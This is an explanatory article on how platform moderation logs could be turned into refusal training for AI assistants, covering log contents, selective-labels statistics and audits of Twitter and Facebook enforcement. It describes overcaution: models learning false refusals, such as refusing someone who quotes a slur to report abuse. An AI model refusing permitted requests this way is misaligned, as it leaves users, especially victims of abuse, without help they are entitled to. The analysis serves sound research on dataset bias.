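# What values get learned when content moderation logs become safety training data

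## How removal decisions become training data for refusals

Content moderation is deciding what users may publish on an online platform. Moderators approve posts, take them down or attach warnings. Some are paid staff, some are volunteers, and many are bots, programs that apply rules automatically. A moderation log records their actions, and on a large platform it contains millions of entries.

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a fraud. Teaching the language model behind an assistant when to refuse takes a great many examples of what is and is not acceptable, and paying people to write them is expensive. Moderation logs already contain millions of such judgements. But moderators don't always follow their rules, and a model trained on their logs learns from what they did.

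### What a row in the log contains

Reddit's logs are the easiest to study because some of its communities, called subreddits, publish them. Each subreddit has its own volunteer moderators. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) lists the essentials of a log entry as the type of action, the moderator who took it, the user or content affected, and the reason. The documentation for redditwarp, a software library for reading Reddit data, also lists an identifier and the time of the action. Entries stay available for 90 days, and only the subreddit's own moderators can read them unless they invite a bot that republishes the log. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) reports 64 types of action in the logs of 126 subreddits, from removing a comment to banning a user or editing the community's rules. Bots took 73% of the roughly 25,800 actions a day.

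Here is an invented row, with the comment's text filled in. The comment quotes a slur in order to condemn it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] and nobody said a word. Shame on all of us." |
| Action | Remove comment |
| Moderator | mod_17 |
| Time | 14 March, 21:07 |
| Reason | Hate speech |

Many log entries have no usable reason. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected log entries on 3.7 million comments from 24 subreddits and could interpret a reason for only 594,000 of them, about one in six. Even a stated reason may have little to do with the comment's wording. Some comments were removed because they had drawn ten or more reports, others because the author's account was too new or had too low a score from other users. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole thread under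 review. A training example made from such an entry attaches the label "remove" to text that may have had nothing wrong with it.

The row also leaves out most of what a careful moderator would want to know. The bus comment might be a reply in a thread about harassment on public transport, or a provocation in a thread about something else. Its author might be a regular or have a long history of baiting people. Complaints from other users appear only if the stated reason mentions them.

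The largest omission from moderation logs is posts that no moderator looked at. Moderators examine only some of what people publish (selective review), and the log doesn't record the rest. Samory could separate approved comments from unreviewed ones only by combining the logs with an archive of everything posted in the same subreddits. Researchers without access to logs have to reconstruct the labels from what they can see on the site. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reuses a dataset of about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits, collected by streaming comments as they appeared and checking 24 hours later which ones were gone. It adds ordinary comments from archive files as the "keep" examples. In data of this kind, "keep" includes both comments that a moderator read and approved and comments that no moderator read.

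Logs from other platforms have different gaps. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, companies file a statement of reasons with a public database when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists fields for the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, the category of harm, the dates, who flagged the content, how far the decision was automated, and up to 5,000 characters on the facts. Platforms must fill in the facts and the ground, so every statement should contain a reason. But the Commission's sample record has no field for the text of the post, and nobody can train a language classifier on the records without that text. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms, found that software enforced the vast majority of the decisions.

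### From the log to the model

Someone has to convert a row in a moderation log into a training example before a model can be trained on it, and there is more than one way to do that.

The most direct method is to train a classifier on the logged texts and decisions without changing them. A classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Given the bus comment, it outputs a probability that the right answer is "remove". Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to raise this probability for the bus comment and for similar texts. Which texts count as similar depends on the other rows in the log. If moderators removed nearly every logged comment containing that slur, the classifier can predict the label from the word alone, without using information about who is speaking and why.

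A developer can use such a classifier as a guard model, which screens the requests sent to an assistant or the answers it gives. If the person who wrote the bus comment asks for help with a complaint to the bus company and repeats the word the man used, the guard model may block the request. The developer can also use the classifier to filter the assistant's training data, removing any text that scores high. The damage is then harder to notice because the filtering doesn't itself cause refusals, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of people quoting abuse in order to object to it.

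Another way is to write a demonstration, which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. The bus comment is not a request, so somebody has to make one up, for example "Write a short post about a man calling my sister a [slur]", and pair it with a polite refusal. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to refuse requests of that kind. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced similar pairs at scale for a guard model. They asked one language model to decline harmful requests, and took the compliant answers from an older model that complies more readily. Whoever writes the request based on the bus comment also decides something that mod_17 never did, that an assistant should not write what a forum would not publish.

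The decision can also enter training as a reward signal, a number that rates how good an answer was. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Training then adjusts the assistant's model to produce answers that score high.

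Removals could enter training as comparisons, in which a comment that stayed up is preferred to one that came down, or as a penalty. In a hypothetical case, a reward model scores an answer 0.8 and a classifier trained on the moderation log estimates its chance of removal at 0.6. If the developer subtracts the second number from the first, the answer is left with 0.2. An answer that quotes a slur while explaining why it is hurtful would lose most of its score. The model can recover the lost score by paraphrasing, masking the word or refusing to discuss the subject, and the penalty does not favor paraphrasing over refusing.

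Constitutional training provides the signal without asking people to compare every pair of answers. The developer writes down principles, and a model judges or revises answers according to them. Those judgements and revisions become the training data, so the process doesn't require any moderator's decisions.

### Removing a post and refusing a request

A removal often doesn't show what an assistant should do, though all of these conversions assume it does. Removals determine what a user may publish in a particular place, to a particular audience, while refusals concern help that an assistant would usually give in private. A subreddit could reasonably ban a slur even in quotation, because the rule is easy to apply and keeps the word off the page. That doesn't mean an assistant should refuse to help someone who quotes the slur to report a man who used it on a bus.

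Many removals have no bearing on what an assistant should refuse. Moderators take down comments that consist of a bare link or break a formatting rule, but an assistant that refused to provide links would be a worse assistant. Alipour and colleagues found that spam, bare links and formatting violations make up a larger share of the cases on which moderators agreed than of those on which they disagreed. Cleaning a log by keeping only the undisputed cases would therefore raise the proportion of examples that are irrelevant to an assistant.

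The opposite mismatch also occurs, because some harmful requests would look harmless on a forum. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead whoever relies on the valuation. A volunteer moderator might not notice the question, and would quite likely leave it up if they did.

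*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a disconnect between trust and safety, the profession that runs platform moderation, and the field of responsible AI, with different vocabularies and lists of harms. AI risk frameworks, for instance, have to cover harm that a system does to its own users as well as attempts by malicious users to exploit it.

Limited technical evidence suggests that the gap matters. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tried a model trained on toxic online posts as the base for a classifier of harmful prompts and answers. It generalised poorly to other types of harm, and they chose a general-purpose model instead. They give no figures for this comparison, so the evidence is weak.

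### What might come along with the labels

If a developer trains on the log anyway, the model could learn three things nobody meant to teach it, in addition to the written rules.

One is a hidden priority, a pattern in what moderators remove that the written rules do not state. Perhaps the moderators of the subreddit with the bus comment are tired of arguments about racism and remove such threads early, citing whichever rule is nearest. A model trained on their decisions could learn to treat the topic itself as suspect, which nobody would expect from reading the rules. An unwritten pattern can also reflect a legitimate local custom. Samory points out that the norms of particular communities remain largely unwritten, which is why researchers look for them in moderators' decisions. But in the log, a legitimate custom looks the same as a private dislike.

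Another is collateral suppression, the removal or refusal of legitimate speech because it resembles forbidden speech or shares its topic, words or speakers. The bus comment is an example. The log records one mistake about one comment, but a guard model that has learned the mistake can repeat it for everyone who quotes abuse to report it. In an assistant, this produces false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the developer's own rules allow. People who receive the abuse presumably lose the most, since they have the most reason to quote it.

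Moderation decisions are also inconsistent. Another moderator might have approved the bus comment, and a nearly identical comment may appear in the log with the opposite label. How much of this inconsistency reaches a model depends partly on who prepares the data. Samory discarded comments on which moderators had taken conflicting actions, while Alipour and colleagues kept them and treated the last action as correct.

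### What developers have disclosed

How much this matters in practice depends on whether developers use platform logs, and there is little public evidence about that. Apart from a leaked Chinese dataset apparently built for a censorship system, the clearest documented case is Reddit's harassment filter. Android Authority reported in 2024, based on text in Reddit's app and a support page, that the filter runs on a large language model. Reddit trains it on moderators' actions and on content that its internal tools and enforcement teams have removed. But the filter finds harassing posts on Reddit for moderation, which is quite different from an assistant refusing requests.

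AI developers mostly describe safety training data that people or models produced for the purpose, or that came from conversations with assistants. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier largely from its own traffic. The labelling instructions exempt hate speech quoted for commentary and would have exempted the bus comment.

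Developers of open guard-model datasets disclose the most about how their data was made. According to Dinută and colleagues, a GPT model generated 85% of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples. For Aegis 2.0, another such dataset, both human annotators and a jury of models labeled 34,000 exchanges between people and language models.

Choi and colleagues built a training set of 56,653 examples. About a third concern finance, healthcare and law, and a language model wrote the harmful prompts for these from a list of technical terms. The rest came from public chat logs, prompts that users had devised to get around safety training, and older safety datasets written by people. Three commercial models then assigned the harm categories. To balance harmful and harmless chats, the team used labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier. So an earlier moderation system can shape a new safety dataset even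 when the dataset includes no platform logs. If that earlier system had learned from moderators' removals, the moderators' habits could carry over into the new dataset.

The descriptions are much broader for the leading assistants. OpenAI gets the feedback for its RLHF from AI trainers, employees, users whose settings allow it, and red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also keeps sources whose content violates its policies out of its training text, and describes the text behind GPT-5.5 as ["curated and filtered for quality and safety"].

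Anthropic's list of training data sources for its Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, includes public web pages, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in, and data generated inside the company. According to the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, paid workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says the later stages of training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of principles.

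According to ConductAtlas's summary of Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy, the company may train on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training. A collection of these conversations resembles a moderation log, but it concerns what people ask an assistant, so it avoids part of the mismatch between removing posts and refusing requests. The summary does not specify whether Anthropic uses the conversations to teach the model to refuse, or what other uses they have.

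Developers disclose their training data only by category. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data and the types of labels. *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compares the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that neither company identifies a specific dataset. A category such as "non-public data from third parties" may or may not include a platform's moderation log. xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing in part that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

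AI developers are becoming less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of these companies, reports an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data is among the subjects they reveal least about. An outsider cannot tell from these disclosures whether OpenAI or Anthropic has used a platform's removal decisions to train refusals.

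## What a model can and cannot infer from removal decisions

If a developer does train a model on a moderation log, what the model learns depends on how posts came to a moderator's attention. A moderator who removes a post has normally done two things: looked at it, and judged that it breaks a rule. A list of removals shows only the combined result. With x standing for the text of a post, and the vertical bar for "given",

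P(removed | x) = P(reviewed | x) × P(judged violating | x, reviewed).

The first factor on the right measures attention and the second measures judgement. A classifier trained on removals estimates their product.

### Attention and judgement

Suppose moderators are equally strict about scams and hate, and remove 90% of the violations they review in each category. They review 60% of the scams but only 10% of the hateful posts. The third row of the table describes a different team, which reviews many hateful posts but considers most of them acceptable.

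| Posts | Reviewed | Removed, of those reviewed | Removed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hateful posts | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Hateful posts, tolerant team | 60% | 15% | 9% |

A classifier that can recognise both kinds of post will learn to score scams at about 0.54 and hateful posts at about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, it removes every scam and keeps every hateful post. The moderators removed nearly all of the hate they saw, but anyone testing the classifier would think they tolerated it. Training on the tolerant team's removals would produce the same score for hateful posts, so a tester cannot tell from the score which team the classifier learned from. A larger log would only make the estimate of 9% more precise.

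Using the score as a training penalty without a threshold doesn't help, because an answer that reads like a scam would be penalized six times as much as one that reads like hate.

Review is uneven. On Reddit, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), moderators review posts that users report, that a rule-based bot flags, or that they come across while browsing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prioritizes posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. It also trains its software on every decision the reviewers make. User reports are biased too. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025), Americans were shown mock comments and asked to flag any they would normally report. They were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than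 of the other side. On a forum where most users are on one side, moderators would presumably see more of the abuse aimed at that side. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a large audit of Twitter, found a gap between scams and hate much like the one in the table and attributed it to how platforms allocate resources.

The formula leaves out the many removals that involve no human review. Meta says its technology removes most violating content before anyone reports it. A bot that looks for a forbidden word checks every post, but it only tests whether the word appears. A developer who can identify the bots' removals should model them separately.

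### Selective labels

Researchers call this kind of gap the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), illustrate it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore come from people judges thought safe to release, and may be a poor guide to everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the problem to medical research from 1983 on verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would settle whether they have a disease.

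Court records at least leave the outcome blank for defendants who stayed in jail, whereas moderation datasets usually label unreviewed posts "keep". Some researchers also balance the two labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), for example, trained classifiers on equal numbers of moderated and unmoderated comments. Balancing raises all the scores, so the hateful posts in the table might pass 0.5, but they would still rank below the scams.

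The closest formal analysis, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024), studies medical records that count untested patients as healthy. In its model, the recorded label is the true label if the patient was tested and 0 (healthy) if not. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a classifier trained on such records may recommend fewer women for testing, which would leave even more cases undiscovered.

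Testing a classifier on data held back from training, the usual check, doesn't catch the error because that data has the same gaps. In the worked example, a classifier that keeps every hateful post agrees with the log on 91% of those posts. One that removes them all agrees on only 9%, although the moderators would have backed 90% of its decisions if they had reviewed the posts. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data available for evaluating a new system came from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

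### When the ranking survives

A more honest approach treats the posts that nobody removed as unlabelled. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what a classifier can learn from data of this kind, in which some of the positive examples carry a label and everything else could be either positive or negative. For a moderation log, let y = 1 if moderators would remove the post on review, and s = 1 if they did remove it. Elkan and Noto assume that every positive example has the same chance, c, of getting a label. Then

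P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x).

This is the first formula with a constant, c, in place of the review rate. If moderators review 10% of all posts regardless of content, a post they would remove nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and one they would remove two times out of ten scores 0.02. The scores are far too low but in the right order. To get the right decisions, the developer lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.05 here.

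Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled examples that it did not train on. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, twenty such examples gave 0.1928. The estimate relies on every labelled example being a clear positive, so it would come out too low for posts that moderators disagree about. The method also assumes that negative examples never get a label, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of removals made in error at about one in ten. So y has to mean "moderators would remove this" rather than "the rules forbid this", and even when the method works, the classifier learns the moderators' mistakes along with their correct decisions.

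If the chance of review varies by topic, the model can also rank posts in the wrong order. For example, moderators might choose to remove only 20% of pushy advertisements that look a bit like scams. If they review these advertisements as often as scams, 60% of the time, the model scores each one 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, above the hateful post at 0.09. Any threshold low enough to catch the hateful posts also removes the advertisements, most of which moderators would have approved.

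A developer who knew the review rates could correct for them. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) weights each labelled example by one divided by its chance of getting a label. Each removed hateful post would then count as ten, and the nine removals per hundred would become ninety. But developers rarely know these rates and cannot work them out from the log alone. A post may have stayed up because moderators were unlikely to see it or because they were unlikely to object. Bekker and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which without some assumption about each post's chance of review.

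### What a threshold does to disagreement

Thresholds cause problems even when moderators review everything. Say 60% of a subreddit's moderators would remove the comment about the man on the bus from the previous section, and 40% would keep it. A well-calibrated classifier scores it 0.6, which is a fair summary of their opinion. But if that score is above the removal threshold, the classifier removes that comment and every similar one, while the human moderators would have left four in ten up.

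*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a commercial file of American voters. The vendor assigned each voter the most probable race, and the resulting share of African-American voters in North Carolina was 28.2% too low. Errors in the probabilities explained more than half of the shortfall. The remaining 11.9 points came from always picking the most probable label. The paper also proves that this bias remains when the probabilities are correct, unless the model identifies every case with certainty.

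Drawing the label at random in proportion to the score would preserve the 60–40 split but reduce accuracy. A model with a fixed threshold, which always removes the bus comment, would agree with a randomly chosen moderator 60% of the time, while one that draws at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who selects for agreement with the log will therefore choose the threshold. Random verdicts would also be hard to justify to the people whose posts were removed.

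Amplification also has causes other than the threshold. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in a controlled image task that the strength of amplification was related to the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and to the amount of training data. Amplification occurred mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than its correct class. Something similar seems likely for quoted abuse, since a slur is much easier to detect than the purpose of the person quoting it.

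A score of 0.6 can mean that moderators disagree, but it can also have other causes. They might all want to remove a certain kind of post and see only 60% of those posts. Or they might all remove one kind of post and keep another, and the classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart. Distinguishing these cases requires several verdicts on the same post. *Venire* (2024), which proposes a system that sends selected cases to panels of moderators, notes that real moderation logs mostly contain one verdict per post.

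### Several rules, one log

Even if moderators reviewed every comment and all agreed, their decisions could fit more than one rule. Suppose every logged comment containing a particular slur was a racist attack, and moderators removed them all. "Remove comments that contain the slur" fits this log perfectly. So does "remove comments that attack people for their race", if the two rules agree on all the other comments. Only one of these rules would remove the bus comment, and nothing in the log favours either rule.

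D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, found the same in classifiers of toxic text. The verdict on roughly 30% of the texts could change with the random seed, and models sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously. So what looks like a moderator's hidden priority in a trained model may partly be an accident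 of training. Retraining with a few different seeds is an easy way to check.

When review is uneven, however, the wrong rule fits the log better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis very well in the training images, so training with a new seed would still have rewarded the model for using it. Likewise, in the worked example, a rule that spares hateful posts is the best predictor of removals.

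A developer can find out which rule a model has learned by showing it matched pairs, such as the bus comment and the same slur used as an insult. To learn which rule the moderators had in mind, somebody would have to show them the pairs as well.

### Recovering the missing factor

Extra records or assumptions make it easier to separate moderators' attention from their judgement. If the log also records approvals, the simplest improvement is to train only on the posts that moderators reviewed. In the example, moderators removed 90% of the hateful posts they opened, and a classifier trained on the reviewed posts alone would learn that rate. The rate holds for unopened posts only if they are no different from opened posts with the same text. That is doubtful when moderators open a post because they know its author or have seen the rest of the thread. Human preference ratings can also depend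 on context that the dataset omits. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the data may narrow the answer only to a range.

**Separate models of review and verdict.** Chang and Wiens train one model to predict who gets tested and another to predict who is ill. The second starts from the tested patients and makes provisional guesses about the others. Training then adjusts it so that the product of the two predictions matches the records, and the cycle repeats. In simulations and on hospital data about sepsis, this reduced the bias between groups without making the predictions less accurate overall. The method needs records of who was tested, and it can't learn about kinds of patients who were never tested. It works best when something affects testing but not illness. On a forum,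 the hour at which a post appeared might similarly affect whether it gets reviewed but not whether it breaks the rules.

If a log records only removals, Bekker and colleagues' method can still fit models of both the chance of review and the verdict, provided that the chance of review depends on fewer attributes than the verdict does. This would hold if review depended on time of day and thread length, but probably not if it depended on user reports, because users react to the same words that moderators judge.

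If moderators record a reason code for each removal, a developer can discard removals that had nothing to do with the text, such as those made because an account was new, and train a separate classifier for each rule. If moderators cited the real reason, the codes identify the rule behind each removal. The developer can't use the codes to estimate how often moderators reviewed posts, because a post that nobody opened has no code. That estimate requires categories that apply to every post, removed or not. Bekker and colleagues show that Elkan and Noto's method works within each category if the chance of review is constant there, given some further assumption such as the existence of clear-cut violations.

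When logs record who was on duty, differences in how much moderators review can help estimate how unreviewed posts would have been judged. Suppose the team reviews 30% of hateful posts and removes 27% when one moderator is on duty, but reviews 10% and removes 9% when another is. The extra 20 points of review produced 18 extra points of removals, so 90% of the additional posts reviewed were removed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out when such a calculation is valid for all posts. Cases must be assigned to decision-makers at random, and the decision-makers must differ in how often they reveal the outcome, which here is the verdict on a post. Unrecorded circumstances that affect this difference must also be unrelated to the outcome. Without that last condition, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate.

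The bail method also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on who made the decision, which fits moderation less well. Whether a defendant returns to court doesn't depend on which judge granted bail, but the moderator who opens a post usually also decides whether to remove it. If the more attentive moderators are also stricter, the calculation can't separate attentiveness from strictness. It would be safer if one person chose which posts to open and another judged them. The developer would also need a duty roster, since a log of actions doesn't show who was working when a post went unnoticed.

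The most dependable remedy is a random audit, in which moderators judge every post in a random sample of everything published. The chance of review is then known and doesn't depend on content, so the sample gives the verdict rate directly. Dividing the log's removal rate by the verdict rate gives the review rate. For example, a 9% removal rate and a 90% verdict rate imply a 10% review rate. The main assumption is that moderators judge audited posts as they judge ordinary ones, which may not hold if they know about the audit or see less context.

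Facebook (2019) described measuring how much of what users see breaks its rules, including content that nobody had detected or reported. Meta measures its error rate by auditing only removals, and such an audit cannot reveal what moderators missed.

Violations are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which means a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 29 hateful tweets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper way to measure how common violations are. It samples risky and widely seen content more heavily, at known rates, and corrects for those rates to keep the estimates unbiased. But the labels come from a language model applying the written policy. A model trained on them would learn the labeling model's interpretation of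 the policy, which may not match the decisions moderators would have made.

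## What platforms delete compared with what their rules say

Outsiders can audit a platform's moderation by copying posts before the platform has had time to delete them, having other people judge the posts by the platform's rules, and checking later which ones are gone. Tonneau and colleagues did this for Twitter, in what they believe is the first global audit of how a major platform enforces its hate speech rules.

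### Hateful tweets that stayed online

The audit began with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it appeared. From these the team sampled 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages and four countries. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's hateful conduct policy of the time, and the majority judgment was used. They also marked scams and adult content in part of the sample. In February 2023, the team checked which tweets had disappeared. The table gives the results for random samples in the eight languages.

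| Content | Tweets | Gone after five months | Difference from similar neutral tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 147 | 56% | +29 points |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% | +17 points |
| Hate | 706 | 20% | none detectable |
| Violent hate (part of the above) | 60 | 20% | none detectable |

The last column adjusts for language, whether the tweet was a reply, and features of the author's account such as its age. A fifth of the hateful tweets were gone, but comparable neutral tweets disappeared at almost the same rate, so most of these removals probably had nothing to do with hate. In the separate samples from four countries, hateful tweets were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral ones. Most of that difference came from India, and without the Indian tweets it fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

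Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but the audit included only 60 of them and would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 15 percentage points. Tweets that all three annotators considered hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one considered hateful. Hateful tweets that drew more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes were, if anything, slightly less likely to disappear.

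Removal rates were low at other times too. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that 3.6% of hateful English tweets were gone after a month, and leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

### Training on Twitter's deletions

If a developer labelled the missing tweets "remove" and the others "keep", 562 of the 706 hateful tweets would get the label "keep", including 48 of the 60 violent ones. One violent tweet that stayed up proposed eradicating indigenous people, according to the researchers' paraphrase. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to remove scams and keep hateful tweets, and its predictions for adult content would be uncertain.

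Lowering the classifier's threshold would help little. Hateful tweets disappeared about as often as neutral ones, so the classifier would score the two about the same, and a threshold low enough to catch hateful tweets would also catch ordinary conversation.

Users made some of the deletions themselves. Of the hateful tweets, 8.6% disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account. Another 11.8% were deleted individually, and Twitter's data does not show whether the platform or the author deleted them. People delete their own tweets out of regret or to tidy up, and a model trained on both kinds of deletion would learn some of those personal choices as if they were Twitter's policy.

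Counting only suspensions would avoid this problem but create another, because a suspension removes everything the account has posted. The researchers examined a group of users whose sampled tweet was neutral. On average, scams made up 23% of the suspended users' other tweets that day, compared with 0.2% for users who weren't suspended. Many of the suspensions were evidently for spamming, but they removed the users' harmless tweets too.

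Discarding the suspensions doesn't work either. The higher removal rate for scams and adult content came almost entirely from suspended accounts, so the remaining data would reveal little about what Twitter wanted to remove. Suspensions also carry some information about hate. After the researchers adjusted for what users posted elsewhere that day and for features of their accounts, users with a hateful tweet in the sample had about 1.7 times the odds of suspension of users with a neutral one. For users with a scam or adult tweet, the odds were 4.6 times as high.

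A model could also learn a bias against a language. Twitter suspended 27% of the sampled users who wrote in Arabic and 2% of those who wrote in Spanish. Hateful tweets don't explain the Arabic figure, because Twitter suspended only 12% of the 75 Arabic-language users who had one in the sample. A multilingual classifier could reduce its errors on this data by treating Arabic text as suspicious regardless of its content.

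Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the audit's tweets were posted, and the new management cut moderation staff and relaxed the rules. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of what they measured to the old team, which was still in place during the first weeks after posting, when most removals probably happen. Excluding accounts that the new owners had reinstated did not change their results. A model trained on today's deletions from X would learn from a different team's decisions under different rules.

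### Why Twitter left hate online

Hate is hard for software to identify. In tests, neither widely used classifiers nor GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hate without flagging many harmless tweets. Even among the 0.5% of tweets that the classifiers scored highest, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted hate without endorsing it. But about half of the hateful tweets fell within the highest-scoring 3.2%, which Twitter could have passed to human moderators. The difficulty of detecting hate is a good reason not to delete it automatically, but it doesn't explain why moderators removed so little of it.

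Scams may have been easier to catch because the accounts posting them behave like bots. Adjusting for two signs of automation, an account's ratio of followers to accounts followed and its tweets per day, reduced the scam premium only from 29 to 27.5 points. But these measures are crude, and Twitter could see much more about an account than the researchers could, so I would not rule this explanation out.

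Image recognition doesn't explain the adult premium, which was larger for adult tweets without flagged media (17.6 points) than for those with it (11.1 points).

Twitter also had too few moderators. In a simulation where classifiers chose tweets and three moderators read each one, the staff that X reported in 2023 could have prevented about a quarter of early engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Understaffing alone does not seem to explain which tweets were removed, though. The simulated team could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and about 1% in Spanish, yet the actual removal rates were 16% and 18%, although both samples were small. A short-staffed team would also presumably start with the most violent or most widely seen tweets, and the audit found no sign of that.

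Hateful content in German was removed no more often than hateful content in other languages, although legal risk should likewise have led to more removals. At the time, Germany's Network Enforcement Act threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal content. But the authorities had mostly fined platforms for reporting and procedural failures, so leaving hate online may not have looked very risky.

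Tonneau and colleagues blame how Twitter allocated its resources, and estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Choosing not to spend that money is a priority of a sort, even if nobody at Twitter decided that scams mattered more than hate. Twitter announced a different priority, presenting hate speech in its transparency report for the second half of 2021 as one of the categories it acted on most. A model trained on the deletions would learn the same thing whether managers chose this outcome or let it happen.

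### Arabic posts removed from Facebook

Platforms also delete posts that seem to break no rule. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Arab users complained that Facebook was removing posts supporting the Palestinians. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked users to send in Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, and collected 448 with enough detail to study. About 82% of these were about the conflict.

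The researchers then hired 106 annotators from Arab countries and had ten of them judge each post. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. They first checked each post against an Arabic translation of Facebook's community standards, and then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. To stay in the study, they had to answer at least 80% of a set of clear-cut test posts correctly.

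Annotators found no violation of Facebook's standards in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements, and personally opposed removal in 71.2%. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33%. They were more evenly divided on the rest.

The annotators were more likely to find violations in posts about Jews, Israel, religious groups and LGBTQ people, many of which contained hate speech, so they weren't simply defending their own side. All ten would have removed a post calling Indians the dirtiest people in the world. They disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts supporting the Palestinians or armed Palestinian groups. None wanted to remove a post asking God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas.

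That post also shows why some of the disagreement may not reflect errors by Facebook. Its standards prohibit praise for people and groups engaged in terrorism, but the definition given to the annotators named no groups. An annotator who regarded Hamas as a legitimate resistance movement could apply that definition carefully and find no violation. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian armed groups and their leaders, so a deliberate, published rule could explain many of the removals. Facebook may also have wanted to avoid legal risk, because it is an American company and the United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation.

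Platforms probably delete some other posts because they are easy to detect. Magdy and colleagues report that Facebook acknowledged in 2024 that it had banned posts containing *shahid*, the Arabic word for martyr, and said it had lifted the ban for posts that broke no other rule. A ban on a word works much like Reddit's keyword filters, and it removes posts by mourners along with posts praising an attack. During the 2021 conflict, some users wrote Arabic letters without their dots to get past Facebook's software, which suggests that those users thought machines were making the decisions. One removed post urged Muslim women to seek knowledge, and the researchers think an algorithm may have mistaken it for an attack on women.

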